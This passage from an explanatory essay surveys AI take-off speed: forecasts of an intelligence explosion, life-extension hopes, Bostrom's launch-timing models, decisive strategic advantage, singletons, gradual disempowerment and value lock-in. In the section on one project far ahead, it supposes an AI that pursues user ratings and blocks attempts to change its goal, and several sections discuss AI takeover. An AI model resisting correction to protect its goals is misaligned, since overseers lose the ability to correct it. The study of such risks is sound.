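| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | After full automation, progress ten times as fast within about 18 months, if r stays at its estimated level and no other bottleneck appears |
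| Christiano | November 2026 | One-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Over 50% chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert |
| Erdil | November 2026 | About 20% chance of the same |

Only the statement by Chan and colleagues is purely about speed. Clark's forecast gives a date for a capability and would be correct even if the successor took years to build. The others combine the date when AI research takes off with the speed that follows, so two people could give the same probability for different reasons.

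Chan and colleagues include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. They give no overall probability of an explosion, though Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they consider one far from certain. They extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will automate AI research projects lasting months.

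Christiano's position is striking because he was the leading defender of gradual take-off. If superintelligence arrived within a year and world output then doubled in one year, the take-off would be fast by his 2018 definition. He recently joined OpenAI's board but gave the interview as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his separate estimate of that risk.

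Naam, who expects slower change, made the sceptical case in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo agree that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and that even the lower one is high enough to justify a serious plan. They differ much more about 2027, when Kokotajlo expects superintelligence and Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

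## Life extension and human enhancement as aims and as predictions

Some people who forecast superintelligence hope it will arrive soon enough to save them from dying of old age. This hope comes from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. That aim is separate from any prediction about take-off, but the two became linked in the 1990s, when the same small group of people discussed both.

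### The extropians and the Singularity

Max More co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the institute brought together people from separate groups interested in life extension, space colonisation and cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The movement's principles, which survive in the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Principles Of Extropy*, call for "an unlimited lifespan" and for neurological augmentation.

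Hanson was a regular on the institute's mailing list. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the debate moved to the extropian list for two weeks. The subject appealed to extropians because an AI that did decades of medical research in a few years might achieve most of their aims within their lifetimes.

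Wanting to extend life and enhance humans doesn't require predicting an intelligence explosion, or vice versa. In *The Transhumanist Declaration*, Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998) hope to overcome ageing, "cognitive shortcomings" and involuntary suffering, but never mention the Singularity. Bostrom reports in his history that transhumanists disagreed about whether a Singularity was likely, and adds that memory drugs, genetic engineering and prosthetics could transform human life without one. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on whether anyone wants a longer life or a better brain.

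Yudkowsky (2000) came close to merging the aim of life extension with the prediction of a Singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he hoped that the Singularity would bring endless life and growth to every human being. He argued that delay would condemn many living people to die of old age, and he wanted his four grandparents to survive until it came. Yet he did not think the Singularity had to include human survival. He wrote that even one certain to exterminate humanity might still be a goal worth sharing, since dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

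Vinge wanted people to take part in the Singularity, so he proposed amplifying human intelligence alongside research on AI. He thought this was probably the easier route, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems. His suggestions included chess tournaments for human–computer teams, portable network access and direct links between brains and computers. He had hoped for a safer path but concluded only that amplification might give people more options. He warned that it could create a "sinister elite" and that human minds have evolved habits of deadly competition that a newly designed mind might lack.

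He also thought that very long lives would eventually require enhancement, because a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would end up repeating itself. A mind that kept growing, though, might have little in common with the person it once was.

### Longevity escape velocity

FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan* defines longevity escape velocity as a hypothetical point at which medical progress adds more than one year to people's remaining life expectancy each year. Suppose a 70-year-old woman can expect to live another 15 years. If new treatments add 0.3 years to her life expectancy over the next year, she will have about 14.3 years left at 71. If they add 1.2 years, she will have about 15.2 years left, more than she had at 70. She could still die in an accident, and the treatments help only if she can get them.

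Kurzweil has predicted more than once when this point will arrive. In his 2001 essay on accelerating returns, he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Life expectancy at birth in the United States rose by less than two years over that decade. By 2024 he expected to reach escape velocity in the early 2030s, about 20 years later than he had first predicted. His charts of computing speed are little help in predicting the date, because life expectancy has never followed a comparable curve.

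The new date also leaves little time, since a drug typically takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to approval. Most of the treatments that could bring escape velocity by the early 2030s would therefore have to be in human trials already, unless AI greatly shortens the process.

### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts such a shortening in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (the critique of Kurzweil mentioned earlier has the same title). He expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. That period begins when "powerful AI" arrives, which he defines as millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical that 100 years of progress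 could happen in one.

Amodei argues that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, and often they could have made the same discoveries much sooner. Biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He therefore thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

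This is a good argument about unused ideas, but a new treatment also needs slow experiments. Cell cultures take days or weeks to grow. Laboratory mice live for two or three years, so testing whether a drug extends their lives takes about that long. One proposed trial of metformin, a diabetes drug, would follow 3,000 older people for six years to see whether the drug delays the diseases of ageing.

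AI could run many of these studies at once without making any of them faster. Suppose each treatment takes ten years to develop and adds two years of life. Developing one at a time adds 0.2 years of life per calendar year. Developing six at a time adds 1.2, which is above escape velocity, although the first treatment arrives no sooner. This gain requires that the treatments don't depend on one another's results and that their benefits add up. The benefits often don't add up, because older people who survive one disease tend to die of another. Curing every cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy in a rich country.

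AI has so far saved more time in designing drugs than in testing them. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, and found a candidate molecule in about 18 months. It first gave the drug to people in 2021, but the first published evidence that it might help patients came in 2025, from a trial with 71 participants. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of about 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The result is promising but needs to be confirmed in larger and longer trials.

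Better design may also reduce failures. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed the first safety trials, well above the usual rate. But only about 40% of a small sample passed the next stage, which tests whether a drug works, close to the industry average.

According to FoundMyFitness, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz hopes that detailed computer models of individual patients will cut trials from years to months or even weeks. But researchers would first have to check such models against real patients, and for ageing the outcomes take years to appear. Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by improving the trial system.

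He has also suggested that AI could double human lifespans within 5 to 10 years. Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025) quotes his reasoning, which assumes that ordinary research would achieve this in a century. Life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, but largely because fewer children died, and medicine cannot repeat that gain. Nobody could confirm a doubling within ten years, because a person aged 70 in 2035 would not turn 150 until 2115.

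### How take-off speed changes enhancement

A take-off lasting decades would give people time to enhance their own abilities. Genetic selection is the slowest route. In 2014 Shulman and Bostrom estimated that parents who chose the best of ten embryos could raise a child's expected IQ by about 11.5 points, assuming far more accurate genetic prediction than today's. The child would then need over 20 years to become a researcher.

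Brain–computer interfaces could help adults sooner. Vinge thought that a link carrying 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients, and that one through the optic nerve might carry a million. But a faster connection doesn't make the brain think faster. Amplification can also become obsolete, as in chess. Human–computer teams of the kind Vinge proposed beat chess programs for a time, but today a human partner adds hardly anything to the best programs.

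Brain emulation, or uploading, has the best chance of keeping pace with AI, because people could copy an emulated mind and run it faster. It requires scanning a brain in great detail, reconstructing its network of neurons and simulating that network on a computer. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has some 600,000 times as many.

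*Superintelligence 27*, part of the same reading guide as *Superintelligence 6*, summarises the case for promoting brain emulation in Bostrom's 2014 book. The case is stronger if one doubts that people can learn to control AI, but weaker if one fears that brain research would first produce AI loosely modelled on the brain, or that emulations would then build AI and expose the world to a second dangerous transition.

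All these routes would probably come too late in a fast take-off, and perhaps in one lasting a year or two. Chan and colleagues' example of a software-driven explosion takes 17 months, while Amodei allows 5 to 10 years for his compressed century of biology, even with millions of AI researchers. If both are right, superintelligence would arrive before most of the medical advances. Enhancement could not then help people keep up with AI, and they would receive it if the superintelligence or whoever controlled it chose to provide it.

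### The cost of waiting for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, so many would also die during a delay.

His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. With a probability x that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy if

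(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure answers a now-or-never question, and waiting can make sense at much lower risks. Take someone with a 1% risk of dying in the coming year, and suppose that success would bring a life so long that one year hardly matters. If launching now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, this person has a 90% chance of the long life. If a year's delay cuts the risk by d percentage points, the chance becomes

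0.99 × (90 + d)%

This is above 90% only if d is more than about 0.9, so the delay must cut the risk by roughly one percentage point. If the initial risk is 50%, half a point is enough, because someone who dies while waiting loses a smaller chance of the long life.

The benefit of a delay depends heavily on age. With the same 10% initial risk, an 80-year-old with a 5% yearly risk of death gains from the delay only if it cuts the danger by almost five percentage points, while a 25-year-old with a 0.1% yearly risk needs a cut of less than a tenth of a point. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch.

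In his timing model, the risk of catastrophe starts at p and falls by a fixed percentage each year. The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. It produces these delays:

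| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

When safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little. When it improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

The model makes short delays look more deadly than they are. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years of life, but most real deaths come in old age. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 11 years instead of eight months, or slightly less if one allows for the population growing older.

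Bostrom's more elaborate models assume that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. In these models, it is often best to reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The plan requires a take-off slow enough to interrupt and a developer with enough of a lead to pause. Bostrom estimates the current leader's advantage at a few months.

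Life extension without superintelligence would lower the risk of dying while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom argues that if people were confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could delay superintelligence for 50 years at a lower risk of death than a ten-year delay carries today. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* complains that he treats this alternative as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replies that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

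### Objections to the probabilities, the aim and the framing

In 2000, Yudkowsky made a similar argument against delay, but he now calls for a global ban on advanced AI. He and his co-author Nate Soares consider superintelligence almost certain to kill everyone, which would put the risk above even Bostrom's 97% limit.

Other critics in the LessWrong discussion object that catastrophe could be worse than death, for example if a few people used AI to enslave the rest. If half of all catastrophes brought 1,400 years of life as bad as the hoped-for life is good, the now-or-never limit would fall from 97% to about 65%. Bostrom adjusts in the other direction, pointing out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

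Some people reject life extension as an aim. One commenter notes that many people, religious or not, would find biological immortality repellent. Bostrom considers the view that a life is complete at about seventy, and answers that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that the patients valued the life they had, but it doesn't suggest that they would risk everyone's life to live for centuries more.

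The Critical Posthumanism Network asks whose idea of enhancement people would be pursuing, and in whose interest. Transhumanists usually answer that people should decide for themselves. That answer works for a drug or an implant, which people can refuse, but nobody can opt out of the risk from superintelligence.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. Bostrom's calculation includes everyone alive, so it is not selfish in the usual sense, but it measures their welfare and mostly leaves out their other wishes.

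Bostrom replies in the LessWrong discussion that he does not endorse this standpoint as the whole of ethics and is working out what one part of a more complicated view implies. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it does not settle the decision about timing. The choice of standpoint matters in practice because it changes how much risk is acceptable. Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, while people who care only about their own survival should accept even more.

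## What each take-off speed implies for the far future

Take-off speed could affect people born long after the take-off, mainly by changing how many groups hold power when superintelligence arrives. If one group develops it far ahead of everyone else, that group's choices might shape the world for thousands of years. If many groups develop it at about the same time, the future depends more on how they compete and bargain.

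### One project far ahead

A fast take-off lasts minutes to days, so a rival three months behind would still have AI below human level when the leader's take-off ended. The leader might then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* defines this as the leader having advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

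A group with that advantage could set up a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can fend off any threat to its rule and effectively control matters such as taxation and territory. The agency could be a dictator, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine, and it might leave most of daily life alone. A future with several independent powers is called multipolar.

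The goals of the first superintelligent system matter in this scenario because nobody could correct them later. Suppose a company trains an AI to earn good ratings from users, and the AI comes to pursue the ratings for their own sake. People can use rival systems of similar ability to expose and replace it, but if no such rivals exist, the AI can block any attempt to change its goal. It has a reason to do so, since an AI with a different goal would collect fewer good ratings. An AI that obeys its makers would avoid this problem, but the future would then depend on what the makers wanted.

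It is doubtful that superintelligence would immediately bring power. A day after becoming superintelligent, a system would still have no army or factories, and other countries would still have nuclear weapons. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments and for supplies of specialised materials. A project with a lead of a few days might therefore achieve little before a rival's own take-off. A lead of several months would be more dangerous, and Bostrom thought the leading project might gain a decisive advantage even without a fast take-off.

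### How a three-month lead grows

Suppose two companies follow the path in Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, but the second starts three months later. The table compares them when the leader's progress becomes ten times as fast, under different assumptions about how quickly others can copy the leader.

| Situation | Rival's delay | Leader's advantage in software quality | Time to close the gap at today's pace |
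|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 months | 1.6-fold | 3 months |
| Tenfold pace | 3 months | 11-fold | 16 months |
| Tenfold pace, rival relies on open models | 4 months | 18-fold | 19 months |
| Tenfold pace, secrets leak ten times as fast | 9 days | 1.4-fold | 2.4 months |

The rival falls no further behind in calendar time, but the leader now makes far more progress each month. If the leader kept up the tenfold pace for another three months, a rival three months behind would trail by 30 months of progress at the earlier pace. Ord expects this widening gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

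Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. Anyone can download an open model, so a short delay spreads power. But a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might keep its best systems for its own research, leaving outsiders with less to copy.

A rival could close the gap overnight by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because it would get the finished system without doing the research. It would still need chips to run the system, and with a tenth of the leader's chips it could run only a tenth as many AI researchers. The stolen model would also go out of date quickly when the leader is improving ten times as fast, so the rival would need continuing access.

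Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, applied similar reasoning to a take-off that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast. A three-year lead at the lower speed, or a lead of about four months at the higher one, would equal about 30 years of ordinary progress, and leads of that size have been enough for conquest in the past. The argument fails if leaks speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo also describes the opposing view, in which projects trade with and steal from one another, and the weaker ones form coalitions against the leader. He later called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed".

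A large lead has safety advantages. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the Situational Awareness essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warns that a tight race brings the greatest risks, because a developer with no lead cannot stop to check its systems without falling behind. He wants much stronger security at American laboratories to keep China from catching up. That security would also make it harder for others to limit the leader's power.

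### Many decisions at once

A moderate take-off lasts months to years. Several companies or governments might reach superintelligence in that time, but most institutions would barely have begun to adapt. 80,000 Hours warns that one company could have 10 or 100 times the intellectual capacity of today's scientific community while the world outside looked much as it does now.

Rulers currently need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to carry out orders. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that loyal AI systems and robots would remove this check. They also worry that a country could turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent one by seizing resources. Russia expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and it still benefits from that land.

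They argue more broadly that rapid progress would leave less time for important decisions. They expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and they illustrate this by compressing the events of 1925–2025 into a decade. In this timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier choice.

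In a decade like that, governments might have to settle who commands automated armies, who owns resources in space and what rights digital minds have, all within a few years. Some of these decisions would be very hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, so the first settlers could keep them indefinitely.

People could leave some of these problems to a superintelligence that shared their aims, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this makes sense for problems such as nanotechnology. But someone could use less advanced AI to seize power before such a superintelligence existed, and treaties and changes of leadership take years, however good the advice. These are strong reasons to act early to prevent power grabs, but weaker reasons to write detailed rules for technologies that nobody has built, because the rules may not fit them.

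### Competition without a winner

A slow take-off, lasting decades to centuries, would give rivals time to copy one another. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed description of a future in which no single project wins. In it, the first human-level AIs are brain emulations, which firms can copy as easily as any other software.

Suppose an emulation costs $2 an hour to run and its work sells for $30. Firms make more copies to earn the difference, until competition pushes the wage down to little more than $2. A person who needs $10 an hour to live can no longer get by on wages, but someone who owns shares or land may become very rich. Hanson expects people to live off such investments. He thinks emulations would respect human property because they would rely on the same laws to deal with one another.

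Hanson's scenario is slow only in the sense that no one gains a large lead over the others. He expects output to double every month or so once brain emulations exist. His hope for humans also depends on their owning assets when wages collapse, and on laws that survive years of extremely rapid change.

People could lose influence without any such collapse. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies serve human interests partly because they need people. People have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and less visible control because companies need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, both kinds of control may weaken.

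A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a financial reason to keep people healthy and educated. If AI companies came to provide 90% of its revenue, it would have more reason to please those companies. Each step towards that situation might look sensible, because the AI does the job better, and no step requires a coup or an AI that disobeys.

Norway is a counterexample, since it gets a large share of its revenue from oil and remains a democracy. It had strong institutions before it found oil, which suggests that voters can keep control if they act before their economic importance fades. But Norway still relies on people to staff its courts, ministries and army, and there is no precedent for a state that has automated those as well.

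### Why speed does not decide who rules

Differences in growth rates can produce a dominant power even in a slow take-off. If two countries start with equal economies, and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 20%, the first economy will be about 55 times larger after 50 years.

A singleton could also form by agreement. In 2005 Bostrom thought one was more likely than not to form eventually, because human societies have tended to combine into larger units. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, and another catastrophe might lead states to accept a stronger world authority. Such an authority could prevent arms races. If it governed badly, though, there would be no other state to overtake it, accept its refugees or set a better example.

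Conversely, many people could share the results of a fast take-off if they had agreed on terms beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whichever reaches superintelligence first. A guaranteed 20% share of all resources has the same expected size as a 20% chance of winning everything. But if the value of resources is proportional to their square root, and owning everything is worth 1, the guaranteed share is worth about 0.45 and the gamble only 0.2.

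The difficulty is making the winner keep its promise. A deal made during a take-off lasting days would probably come too late, because the likely winner would already know it was likely to win. A slower take-off leaves more time to negotiate and to set up ways to check compliance, but it also gives the stronger side more time to notice its advantage.

### How values could become permanent

Value lock-in is when a set of values or institutions becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. A singleton makes this easier, since it has no outside rivals, but several powers could also bind themselves to a permanent treaty enforced by AI.

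Dictators die, their successors have different ideas, and officials reinterpret old laws. A digital institution could avoid these sources of change. Suppose it stores 11 copies of the AI that interprets its constitution, and each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year. Once a year, the institution compares the copies and restores any that differ from the majority. If the errors are independent, six or more copies would be corrupted in the same year only about once in two billion years.

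Real failures are often not independent. All 11 copies might share the same flaw, an enemy might destroy them together, or the AI might face a situation its designers never imagined. The calculation shows only that random decay need not limit how long an institution lasts. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls the blog's own argument that AI could make societies stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy".

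Lock-in could have causes other than a single decision. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of a longer paper, also lists space settlement, the first immortal beings and people's ability to redesign themselves or their descendants. MacAskill is not very confident that any of these will happen, but he thinks they are fairly likely to become possible within the lifetimes of people alive today.

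### Safety, haste and very large numbers

If the future could last that long, even a small change in its prospects might matter more than anything that happens this century. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to put numbers on this. He took the local supercluster of galaxies to contain 10¹³ stars and assumed that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. If simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷, the supercluster could support

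10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ lives at a time

Even if only biological humans settled the supercluster, at 10 billion per star, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters far more than speed to anyone who wants to maximise the total welfare of all future people. Suppose the stars remain usable for a billion years and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving to settle them. Raising that chance to 91% increases the expected number of lives by about 1.1%, and a delay would have to last 11 million years to cancel the gain. Someone who counts only people now alive has to weigh safety against the deaths that a delay would bring.

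The argument for delay holds only if people use the time to reduce the danger. It also covers only when advanced technology arrives, not the speed of take-off, and a slow take-off that began this year could be safer than a fast one that began in 2040.

Many people reject the premise that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death. Bostrom's reasoning also gives enormous weight to tiny probabilities. If a project had a one in 10²⁰ chance of making 10³⁸ lives possible, its expected value would be 10¹⁸ lives, so it would take priority over saving all eight billion people alive today. Most people would see that as a sign that the reasoning is flawed.

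Thorstad also objects, in separate work, that the future may be short whatever people do now. If every century carries a 10% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive about nine more. Cutting this century's risk to 9% adds ten years, a tiny fraction of 11 million. Bostrom's argument therefore works only if the risk later falls to almost nothing, perhaps because a singleton or a trustworthy superintelligence keeps the peace. But an institution stable enough to do that could also preserve bad values for just as long.

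Survival alone is therefore a poor goal. Bostrom defines existential risk to include both extinction and outcomes that permanently cripple humanity's potential. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Astronomical waste* notes that Bostrom coined the phrase for the cost of delay, but that writers now often use it for the cost of a failed or flawed future.

### What to do before anyone knows the speed

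People who expect a fast take-off want developers to work out how to control AI before it begins, since there would be no time to learn from mistakes. Ord lists possible restrictions on AI that improves AI, including monthly limits on capability gains, compulsory pauses at set levels and bans on certain methods. Speed limits would slow a fast take-off, but only if every leading developer obeyed them.

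For a moderate take-off, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip supplies across democratic countries and helping governments use AI. They also suggest agreeing on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Another proposal is to speed up algorithmic research now, so that fewer easy improvements remain when AI takes over that research. This might make the explosion less abrupt, but it would also make the explosion start sooner, leaving less time for their other proposals.

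People who worry about a slow loss of influence have more reason to focus on ownership, taxation and keeping people in positions where their consent matters. These measures would also help in a faster take-off if they were in place when it began.

Chan and colleagues give policymakers three priorities, most of which do not depend on a precise forecast of speed. The first is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. They propose standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast progress is and what limits it, which outside auditors would check. Some auditors might work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power stations. Current reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or do not specify what to measure.

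The second priority is developing ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments could allow further development only with adequate safety measures, require isolated networks for some systems and prepare to pause particular research in data centres. Internationally, they could share information about incidents, rehearse crises in war games and work on ways to verify agreements. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one.

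Their third priority is adaptation. Governments would write emergency plans, strengthen defences against engineered diseases and set legal limits on their own use of AI. Citizens and civil society would get timely access to AI that could help them detect and challenge abuses. Chan and colleagues want this work to start now because legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish.
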